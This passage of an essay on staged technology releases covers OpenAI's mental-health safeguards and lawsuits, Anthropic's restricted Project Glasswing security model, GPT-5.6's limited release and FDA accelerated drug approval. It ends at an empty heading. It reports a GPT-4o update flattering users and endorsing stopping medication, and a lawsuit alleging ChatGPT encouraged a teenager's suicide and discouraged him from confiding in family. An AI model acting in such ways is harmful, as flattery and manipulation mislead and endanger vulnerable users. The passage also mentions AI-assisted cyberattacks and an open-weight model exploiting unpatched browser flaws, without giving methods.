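*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave OpenAI's first published estimates of how common serious problems were. It came out on 27 October 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch, and also reported how often two versions of GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, behaved as the company wanted in difficult test conversations.

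| Problem | Share of weekly users showing signs | Desired behaviour, August GPT-5 | Desired behaviour, October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was roughly 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI warned that small changes in how it detects such rare conversations could change the numbers a lot, and that its system wrongly flags some harmless ones. The figures also do not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, since many people in any large population are in distress.

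The test scores are better evidence of the value of the first three years. OpenAI chose conversations that models tend to fail on, so the 27% figure does not apply to ordinary conversations. Yet the August model was the default for hundreds of millions of people, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company was still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress when it launched the model. OpenAI deployed the improved version on 3 October, seven weeks after the August one. It only then added emotional reliance to the standard tests that every new model must go through, 14 months after describing the risk in its report on GPT-4o. OpenAI had been learning something about the problem for over a year, but had not made what it learned a condition for releasing the next model.

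Some critics thought OpenAI should have tested ChatGPT like a medicine. In The Hill's *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (2023), the philosopher Moti Mizrahi argued that companies should first run controlled experiments on informed volunteers, and that repeatedly releasing products with known safety problems does nothing to solve them. The Turkish experiment shows that he was largely right about schools. Trials are less useful for studying rare harms. At a rate of 0.15%, a trial the size of the one by OpenAI and MIT would include one or two people showing signs of suicidal planning in a given week, far too few to compare versions of a chatbot. Use by millions of people can reveal what such a trial cannot, provided that someone examines the data and acts on it.

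### The lawsuits and the rules that followed

The wider public learned of the problem mainly through lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to their complaint, OpenAI's monitoring software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody had intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. More families sued in the following months, and OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* reports that a court has since coordinated several of the cases into one California proceeding.

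On the day the Raine lawsuit was filed, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* and admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A short test misses this kind of fault, because a model may recommend a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide but fail to do so after weeks of messages.

Within a week, OpenAI announced a 120-day plan, described in Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The plan included sending conversations that showed acute distress to a more careful model. OpenAI added parental controls at the end of September. On 13 October, California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to make clear that the chatbot isn't human when a user might reasonably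 think otherwise. If a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue.

The legislature passed the bill about nine months after a state senator introduced it in January 2025. Schools were slower to respond. Their problem had been public from the start, but most principals still had no written policy after three years. With companionship, much of the delay came before anyone outside the company knew the size of the problem. Legislators had no figures to act on, so a longer gap between models would not have helped them, but earlier publication of the figures might have.

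SB 243 only partly addresses this. From July 2027, companies must report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The state will receive its first regular count more than four and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The count will omit the conversations that matter most, those in which a chatbot should have made a referral and did not.

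### Two attempts to take something back

OpenAI ran ChatGPT on its own servers, so it could withdraw a model at any time, which it could not do with GPT-2. It tried this twice in 2025, with very different results.

On 25 April OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them far too readily. People posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and endorsing decisions to stop taking medication. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished within about a day.

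OpenAI had first offered the update to a small share of users, who seemed to like it, according to the company's 2 May account of the episode. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because the user data looked good. It had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably encouraged the flattery. Because people enjoy flattery, the trial users' approval was poor evidence that the update was safe. OpenAI said that in future it would block launches over problems of this kind, even when the user data looked good. This policy was closer to a stopping rule than its GPT-2 plan had been, though it set no threshold.

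On 7 August OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The removal was meant to simplify the product, and OpenAI did not present it as a safety measure. Many users were furious, and some described losing a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman said paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back, and later promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

The model OpenAI restored was less safe by the company's own measurements. OpenAI reported later that month that GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. In October, clinicians who compared GPT-4o with the improved GPT-5 found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the newer model. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) noted that OpenAI was still offering older, less safe models then. The company had partly addressed the problem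 by passing sensitive conversations from older models to safer ones, so users could keep GPT-4o for most purposes.

Both withdrawals were technically easy, but by the second, people had used what OpenAI was removing for much longer. The April update had been out for three days, and OpenAI replaced it with a version that users already knew and mostly preferred. By August, people had been talking to GPT-4o for 15 months. They were used to its manner, and some found no other model an acceptable substitute. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman admits AI might be moving too fast*, Altman said that some of the complaints came from people who felt that nobody had ever cared for them as ChatGPT had. If so, many of the users at risk of relying on it too much were among those who objected most strongly. This is a more personal form of Collingridge's dilemma, in which the harm itself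 makes the product harder to withdraw.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. Users protested again, but this time the company did not reverse its decision. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had made newer models warmer and their personalities more adjustable in response to complaints the previous August. That 0.1% was still hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI could go ahead despite their objections because nearly everyone else had already switched to other models by then, six months after it first tried to withdraw GPT-4o.

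## Project Glasswing in 2026: giving defenders access first

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to offer to the public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

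Glasswing gave software companies a warning and a delay, whereas ChatGPT had given schools only a warning. Anthropic also published running counts of the flaws it reported and the flaws others fixed, so Glasswing is the most direct test so far of whether a restricted stage gives defenders enough time.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

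Anthropic expected other developers to match these abilities before long, and did not expect all of them to be careful. A model that finds software flaws can help people fix software or attack it, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first. Landolt and colleagues' model of software security supports giving defenders early access, because in that model defenders must complete more steps than attackers.

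The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations received access alongside them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic also lacked safeguards strong enough to stop the public from misusing the model, and said in May that no other company had them either. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model and release models like Mythos to the public once the safeguards were good enough. This condition resembles a stopping rule, but Anthropic itself would judge whether it was met. The condition also covered only Anthropic's safeguards, so the company could have met it while most of the flaws were still unpatched.

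On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners started eight weeks after the first group. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

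The company had acknowledged in April that defending the world's computer systems might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within months.

### What companies fixed in their own software

Within about a month, the partners and Anthropic found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades, according to a May update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries and protects much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

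These are counts of flaws found, and Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed. Outsiders could not check the total because, by convention, researchers keep a new flaw secret for up to 90 days while the software's owner repairs it.

Mozilla's result is better evidence. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Mozilla controls its own code and can send updates directly to its users. It completed this work by 22 May, within seven weeks of the launch and well within any plausible estimate of the lead time.

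Other companies worked quickly with weaker tools. Anthropic had begun selling Claude Security, which scans a company's code and proposes fixes, and customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which was already generally available. Anthropic says Glasswing had spurred many organisations outside the programme to check their own code with generally available models. These organisations benefited from the warning without needing access to Mythos.

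### Slow repairs in volunteer projects

Most commercial software contains open-source components, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Volunteers maintain many of them. Anthropic itself scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Finding a flaw made no one safer until somebody had confirmed that it was real and written a report, and a maintainer had then written and released a fix.

Anthropic (2026) tracks this process on a public dashboard. Openwall (2026), a security website, copied some of the dashboard's figures in May, so readers can see how they changed. In November, the security company VulnCheck published a much harsher assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

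| | Anthropic, 22 May | Anthropic, 2 November | VulnCheck, 9 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | – |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 | 217 |

VulnCheck compared 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, which gives a success rate of 0.6%. According to Anthropic's figures, maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, or 12%.

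The two companies were counting different things. The 37,966 findings are everything the models flagged, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. Maintainers cannot fix a flaw that nobody has told them about, so it is fairer to compare the number of fixes with the number of reported flaws. VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a separate list that gives the status of each finding. The dashboard counts every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied to Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts and found that Anthropic's 629 fixes included VulnCheck's 217.

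Cornelißen also noted that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its article by advertising its product. Anthropic has a commercial interest too, because it sells the model. Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed privately in their own products, where repairs were probably fastest.

Some of VulnCheck's criticisms hold up better than its headline figure. It had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600. Such fixes are good for users, but they also suggest that an attacker could have found the same flaws without Mythos.

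The quality of the reports is another problem. Anthropic gives a "true positive" rate of 94.2%, but this covers only findings that security firms reviewed, and it counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers do not consider worth fixing. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, received five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos. After hours of checking, his team was left with one low-severity flaw. VulnCheck reports that in a later batch of 34, curl rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Experts have scrutinized curl for many years, so its share of valid reports may be lower than average, but each wrong report still takes up a volunteer's time.

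Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders more time, but maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports from other people. Several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

### How long the repairs would take

From the launch in April to the dashboard's November update is about seven months. In that time maintainers fixed 629 flaws, or about 90 a month, and 5,087 − 629 = 4,458 reports remained open. At that rate the remaining reports would take

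$$\frac{4{,}458}{90} \approx 50 \text{ months}$$

to clear, which is until about the start of 2031.

This assumes that Anthropic sends no more reports. Between 22 May and 2 November, it sent about 650 a month while maintainers fixed about 100, so the backlog grew by roughly 550 a month. At those rates, maintainers would never clear it. Another 31,590 findings had not yet reached outside reviewers.

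The calculation is too pessimistic in other ways. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. If half of these reports are wrong, about 2,850 real flaws remain, and fixing them would take 32 months. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss those fixes.

Maintainers also seem to fix the worst flaws first. By 22 May they had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, but only 22 of the other 1,066. Much of the backlog may therefore be minor. Anthropic said at the time that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only finished repairs, and about six in seven of the serious flaws were still open.

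The 629 fixes are also a small part of the repair work under way. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Linux kernel developers fixed over 1,000 vulnerabilities in October alone. The kernel is the core of the operating system on most servers, and companies pay many of its developers. Open-source projects can evidently repair software quickly when enough people work on them full time, which is a reason to doubt that the rate has to stay at 90 a month.

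But a released patch protects only people who have installed it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment by the research group in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 exploited Firefox flaws that Mozilla had fixed in public but not yet delivered to users. So the dashboard's figure of 629 overstates the protection people had received by November, even for the projects it covers.

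### When comparable models became public

Glasswing's lead time would end most clearly if an open-weight model became as capable as Mythos. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), used two kinds of test to estimate how far open-weight models lagged. One consisted of 70 separate security tasks of varying difficulty, and the other required a model to carry out a whole attack on simulated company networks.

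The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June. On the separate tasks, it did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier, and on the networks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2's security skills were similar to those of a model released in February. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so defenders were getting less time.

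AISI described this gap as time for defenders to prepare, but warned that it could not predict when open-weight models would match Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April, had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured. After such a jump, a lag measured during steady progress might underestimate how long open-weight models would take to catch up.

In practice the jump does not seem to have added much time. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, Barry found that the newer GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) described the same result in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October. Six to seven months before that date is late March to late April, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview within that period, on 7 April.

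The AI researcher Nathan Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes an earlier piece of his, written a few weeks before 30 October, in which he said the model's weights had been available for over a month. They must therefore have been public by about mid-September, a little over five months after Glasswing began. Open-weight models are closer to the frontier on general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best one 93 days behind on 3 December, so defenders may not be able to count on even five months next time.

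Anthropic was still restricting Mythos when GLM-5.3 appeared, so the lead time limited how much usable time defenders had. The first partners knew about the need from the start, so they had roughly five months. The organisations that joined in June had about three. Five months was plenty for Mozilla but much too short for the volunteer projects. Even if the lead time was really seven months, maintainers would have had to work about eight times as fast as they did to fix all 5,087 reported flaws in that time.

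The 90-day convention shortens the time further. If Anthropic reported a flaw in July, the software's maintainer could take the full 90 days and not have released a fix when the weights of GLM-5.3 came out.

In June, Uren (2026) argued on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. In AISI's tests, the best open-weight model that month was comparable to models from before Mythos, which suggests the claim was premature, but only by about three months.

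Lambert made a stronger argument. He pointed out that little had visibly changed in the first month after GLM-5.3's release, and concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been an open-weight model in April. If he is right, the stage gave defenders time that nobody badly needed. But GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent five months repairing browsers and operating systems, so the lack of visible change in September is weak evidence of what would have happened in April. It could mean either that the threat was exaggerated or that the head start worked. Lambert still largely stood by his view at the end of October, but after that month's attacks he was "nervous about it".

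### The attacks of autumn 2026

October had so many serious incidents and newly disclosed flaws that people began calling it "Black October". Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, reported that AI had given attackers an edge. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, and an AI tool was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission.

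The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) collects published reports of attacks in which someone states or credibly suspects that the attackers used AI. It lists 80 for all of 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. Cases in which AI reportedly carried out part of the attack itself rose from 13 to 79.

These figures count reports, and journalists and security firms were looking harder for AI by then, so the true increase could be larger or smaller. The site classes AI use as confirmed in only about half of its 289 cases since 2023, and only 57 cases were covered by more than one independent publisher. The NCSC's statement is better evidence that attacks actually rose, because the agency hears from victims directly, but the agency did not give a number.

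The rise is harder to connect to the abilities Glasswing was designed to counter. The NCSC said that attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. AI agents were finding forgotten passwords and unprotected systems faster and more cheaply than people could. Mythos worried Anthropic because it could find flaws that experts had missed for decades, but most of this autumn's attackers did not need such flaws.

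VulnCheck's data support the same conclusion. VulnCheck identified 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic had discovered, and knew of only two that attackers had used. This does not show the other flaws are harmless, because attackers can keep a successful method secret, and a catalogue entry often appears only after the flaw is repaired. But there is no public sign that the backlog of reports caused the attacks.

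It is also unclear how much the open-weight models contributed. The NCSC attributed much of the fall in attackers' costs to attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to hosted models without permission, which the developer of a closed model can at least try to stop. The NCSC did not say how much the software, the open models and the resellers had each contributed. The rise began in September, by which time GLM-5.3 was probably available, but the attack software was spreading at the same time.

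The rise in disclosed flaws is partly good news, because many of the disclosures that made October look alarming came from defenders. Three weeks before it reported the rise in attacks, the NCSC said that companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in single updates and that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

The autumn therefore exposed a gap in the head start, which the partners had used mainly to repair software that millions of people share. A repaired browser gives little protection to an organisation that leaves an old password active, and the organisation could remove that password in an afternoon without access to any AI model. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. Organisations had a warning and enough time to adapt in simple ways like this, but many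 did not.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's list of customers

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5.6, went through a much shorter restricted stage. This time the White House requested it, asking OpenAI in late June to offer the model to a small group of approved partners before releasing it more widely. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

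On 26 June OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to the model. Fortune (2026) linked the arrangement to a 2 June executive order that required agencies to design a system for vetting models before release. The system did not exist yet, so OpenAI and the government improvised. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The government then lifted its restrictions, and *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gave 9 July as the general release date.

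The restricted stage lasted 13 days, about one day less than Anthropic's figure for the average time needed to patch a serious flaw. That was too short to give society much time to adapt, though this was probably never the stage's main purpose. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reported that the administration wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model.

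The stage had one clear advantage over Glasswing as a way of informing a decision, because someone other than the developer decided whether to continue. But the government had not published what results would have led it to say no. Both restrictions applied only to outside customers and did not limit the companies' internal use of their models.

The general release of GPT-5.6 did not end Glasswing's lead time in the strict sense, because OpenAI hosted the model and could still restrict its use.

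### Who gets early access

Giving some customers early access to a model invites the complaint that it favours insiders. The government approved GPT-5.6's first customers case by case, and TechSpot said the criteria were unclear. OpenAI did not name the customers or say what kinds of organisation they were, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials chose those most able to protect the public or the ones they knew best. OpenAI said it did not want government-controlled access to become the norm.

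Glasswing was more open about its main partners, but they included some of the world's richest companies. Two partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products and received the strongest available tool before most of their competitors.

There is a good case for giving early access to a small number of companies, because they make the software that nearly everyone uses and one repair can reach many people. Giving Mythos to Mozilla, for example, protects Firefox users who have never heard of the model. Spreading the same access evenly over thousands of small firms would probably have prevented less harm and made a leak more likely.

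The argument is weaker for organisations whose problems are in their own systems. A hospital may have software nobody else uses, or equipment its staff have set up badly, and a partner's repairs will not help with either. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced security tools. About 200 organisations had access then, at most one in a thousand of those that would need it.

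Foreign defenders' access also depended on the US government. Anthropic extended Glasswing to more than 15 countries on 2 June, and later that month the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had to suspend both models for all customers. About two weeks later, the government allowed it to offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, and Fable 5 returned within days. Defenders who need a government's permission to use a model can lose access in the middle of a repair, a risk that attackers using downloaded models don't face.

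On 6 October Anthropic introduced three levels of access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, for which qualifying security professionals could apply. This opened the programme to many more defenders than the original partnership included. By then, anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for at least a few weeks.

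## Accelerated approval of medicines in the United States

American drug companies have had less freedom than OpenAI, which decided for itself what to study after releasing ChatGPT and when to publish the results. In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, began letting companies sell promising drugs early if they agreed to finish testing them afterwards. This programme, called accelerated approval, has produced more than thirty years of evidence on whether people learn from a first stage and act on what they learn.

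### The bargain of 1992

A company seeking accelerated approval can rely on a surrogate measure, a quickly observed result that stands in for the outcome that matters. For a cancer drug, this is usually the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The FDA has to judge the measure "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company can then start selling the drug, but it must complete a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer, feel better or function better. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the accelerated approval to a regular one. If it fails, or the company never completes it, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

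Each accelerated approval covers one use of a drug, so a drug can lose its approval for one cancer and keep it for another. The FDA granted 344 of these approvals between 1992 and the end of 2024. Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that supports the programme, reports in *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* that 54% had become regular approvals, 13% had been withdrawn and 32% were still unresolved. The programme began with HIV drugs, but cancer drugs now receive 85% of accelerated approvals, according to Fortune (2024). Europe and Japan have their own forms of conditional approval.

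### How drugs passed without showing a benefit

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined what became of these promises. It used public FDA data to track 46 cancer drug approvals granted from 2013 to 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up. It counted a drug as beneficial if a confirmatory trial showed that it lengthened patients' lives or improved their quality of life.

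By that standard, 20 of the 46 (43%) had shown a benefit, but the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval. Another 10 (22%) had been withdrawn, and 7 (15%) were unresolved after a median of 6.3 years. At least nine of the 29 conversions were therefore for drugs that had not been shown to help patients live longer or better.

The FDA could do this because it accepts other evidence of success. Liu and colleagues also examined all 48 conversions among cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2023. Nineteen relied on longer survival, 21 on progression-free survival (the time before a patient's cancer worsens or the patient dies), and seven on tumour shrinkage. One went ahead although the confirmatory trial had failed. So in more than half of the conversions, the second round of evidence was another surrogate measure.

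A reasonable argument for accepting progression-free survival is that patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug once their cancer worsens, which shrinks the difference in survival between the groups. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) adds that some trials are too small to detect a survival benefit. A drug on Liu and colleagues' list of failures may therefore work. But the link between measures like progression-free survival and survival itself varies widely between cancers, and a company can measure quality of life even where survival is hard to compare. In AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), Liu pointed out that insurers were already paying for these drugs, so there was "no reason that they can't be tested more commonly on meaningful clinical endpoints".

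The confirmatory trial also often studies different patients. In 30 of the 48 cases, the regular approval was for a different use, commonly for patients at an earlier stage of treatment. This can bring a good drug to more people, but Liu's co-author Edward Cliff warned that it may leave unanswered whether the drug benefits the original patients. He also said that the FDA gives up much of its leverage when it converts an approval, because it then has more difficulty getting further trials finished or withdrawing the drug.

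### Why the weakest drugs take longest

The trials also tend to take longest for the drugs that most need them. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers 102 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs that the FDA granted between 1992 and 2022 and had converted to full approval by August 2024. The median conversion took 3.1 years, but the time varied with what the FDA knew about the drug when it granted accelerated approval.

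| Known at accelerated approval | Median years to regular approval, if yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory trial already under way | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Label carried a boxed warning, for the most serious risks | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| First trial showed low clinical benefit | 3.8 | 2.4 |

Some of this has an innocent explanation. Trials can confirm a large effect sooner and with fewer patients. The study also measured time from approval, so trials that started before approval had less left to do when the measurement began.

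Money probably explains some of the rest, because a company that doubts its drug has much more reason to delay the confirmatory trial. Suppose a drug earns $300 million a year and its maker thinks it has a 40% chance of passing. Finishing the trial a year sooner means a 60% chance of losing a year's sales, an expected loss of $180 million. If the maker were 95% sure of the drug, the expected loss would be only $15 million, and it might gain more than that if good results persuaded insurers to cover the drug and doctors to prescribe it.

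Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the health department's inspector general, which found that of 104 drugs with unfinished trials, 35 had missed the trials' original completion dates. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, had spent more than $18 billion over about four years on drugs whose trials were late. NPR (2022) reported an analysis that found drugs with accelerated approval had 26% more price increases over ten years than other medicines.

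This evidence does not prove that any particular company stalled. Drug makers whom Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed admitted the incentive exists but said the vast majority of companies act in good faith. Tibau and colleagues cannot separate deliberate delay from the ordinary difficulty of testing a weak drug. They also left out 34 approvals that were still unresolved, whose trials probably include some of the slowest.

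### Recruiting patients after a drug goes on sale

Even a company that wants to finish the trial quickly may struggle to, because patients have less reason to join once the drug is on sale. Before approval, the trial may be a patient's only chance of getting the drug. After approval, a doctor can prescribe it, and a patient who joins the trial risks being assigned to the comparison group and going without.

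Once doctors use a drug routinely, it can also become part of the standard treatment that researchers need to compare it with. This happened with Folotyn, which received accelerated approval in 2009 for a rare lymphoma. When the FDA reviewed the case in 2023, Folotyn's maker had still not completed the confirmatory trials. The trials were not under way when the FDA approved the drug, and recruitment became harder as doctors adopted it. The company had also failed to settle on a dose for combining Folotyn with other medicines, and the drug changed owners in 2019. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the new trial should finish in 2030, 21 years after approval.

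A regulator can do something about this version of Collingridge's dilemma. If the company enrolls the participants for its confirmatory trial before sales begin, the first stage can't take them away. In 2022 the FDA advised the maker of a lymphoma drug, camidanlumab tesirine, not to apply until its confirmatory trial was well under way, and Premier Research's *Accelerated approval and confirmatory trials* says the application had to wait for full enrolment. Under this approach, patients outside the trial wait longer for the drug.

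### Makena: twelve years on the market

Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth. In a trial of women who had already had one premature birth, 36.3% of those who received Makena's active ingredient gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% of those on placebo, according to *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate in women*. The researchers stopped the trial early because the benefit seemed clear. The FDA then granted Makena accelerated approval in 2011 and required another trial.

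That trial, PROLONG, reported in 2019 and did not confirm that the injection prevented premature births or improved newborns' health. *17-Alpha-Hydroxyprogesterone vs. Placebo for Preventing of Recurrent Preterm Birth* pooled the results of randomised trials and found neither benefit. The injection could also cause blood clots, depression and allergic reactions, so FDA staff saw no reason to keep it on sale.

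The FDA proposed withdrawing Makena in 2020, and the maker asked for a hearing. The Hospitalist reports that the hearing took place in October 2022 and that the agency announced its decision on 6 April 2023. It took about eight years to learn that Makena probably didn't work, and over three more years to remove it. The second delay had nothing to do with science, since the FDA had its evidence and legal authority throughout.

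Fortune (2023) called Makena's withdrawal the first time the FDA had formally forced off the market a drug approved on promising early data. Makers had always withdrawn such drugs voluntarily once the FDA made its intentions clear. In 2011, after an 11-month dispute, the FDA revoked the cancer drug Avastin's approval for breast cancer, but the drug stayed on the market. *Trends and postmarketing outcomes of accelerated approvals*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports that manufacturers requested 92% of withdrawals. Most withdrawals are therefore easier than Makena's, but a company that refuses to cooperate can keep a failed drug on sale for years.

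Patients can resist a withdrawal too. Elevidys, a gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial. Treated patients improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and those on placebo by 1.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. The FDA still gave it regular approval for patients who could walk and accelerated approval for those who could not. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency demanded that the maker stop shipping it. Patients and parents campaigned to get it back, and the FDA let shipments resume for patients who could walk. OpenAI similarly restored GPT-4o after users objected to its withdrawal, although the parents had a far more serious reason to object.

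### Aduhelm and the choice of measure

Accelerated approval is meant for drugs whose benefit to patients is not yet known. With Aduhelm, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, the FDA already had trial results on patients' symptoms, and its outside advisers had voted that those results did not justify regular approval. In June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval instead, because the drug cleared amyloid plaque, a protein deposit, from the brain. Three advisers resigned. The drug's initial price was $56,000 a year, and Medicare announced that it would restrict coverage of this class of drugs while it gathered more evidence.

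Biogen, the maker of Aduhelm, later abandoned the drug and ended its confirmatory trial. Patients had already taken the drug, but the trial never established whether it worked. IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* dates the withdrawal of the approval to November 2024.

A drug's effect on a reasonable surrogate can also be far too small to predict a benefit. Exondys 51, another drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, raises levels of a missing muscle protein. Key FDA staff thought that reaching 10% of the normal level might predict a benefit. Patients in the trials reached less than 1%, but the FDA approved the drug in 2016. Its maker has missed the deadline for confirmatory data and still sells the drug.

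After the Aduhelm affair, the health department's inspector general reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three. According to its report, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, the FDA had approved all three despite objections from its own reviewers or advisers. Two of the drugs are now off the market, and the confirmatory trial of the third is late. The inspector general recommended that the FDA define when an internal council must advise on an application. The FDA disagreed and had not adopted the recommendation when the inspector general closed it in May 2026.

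### What patients gained

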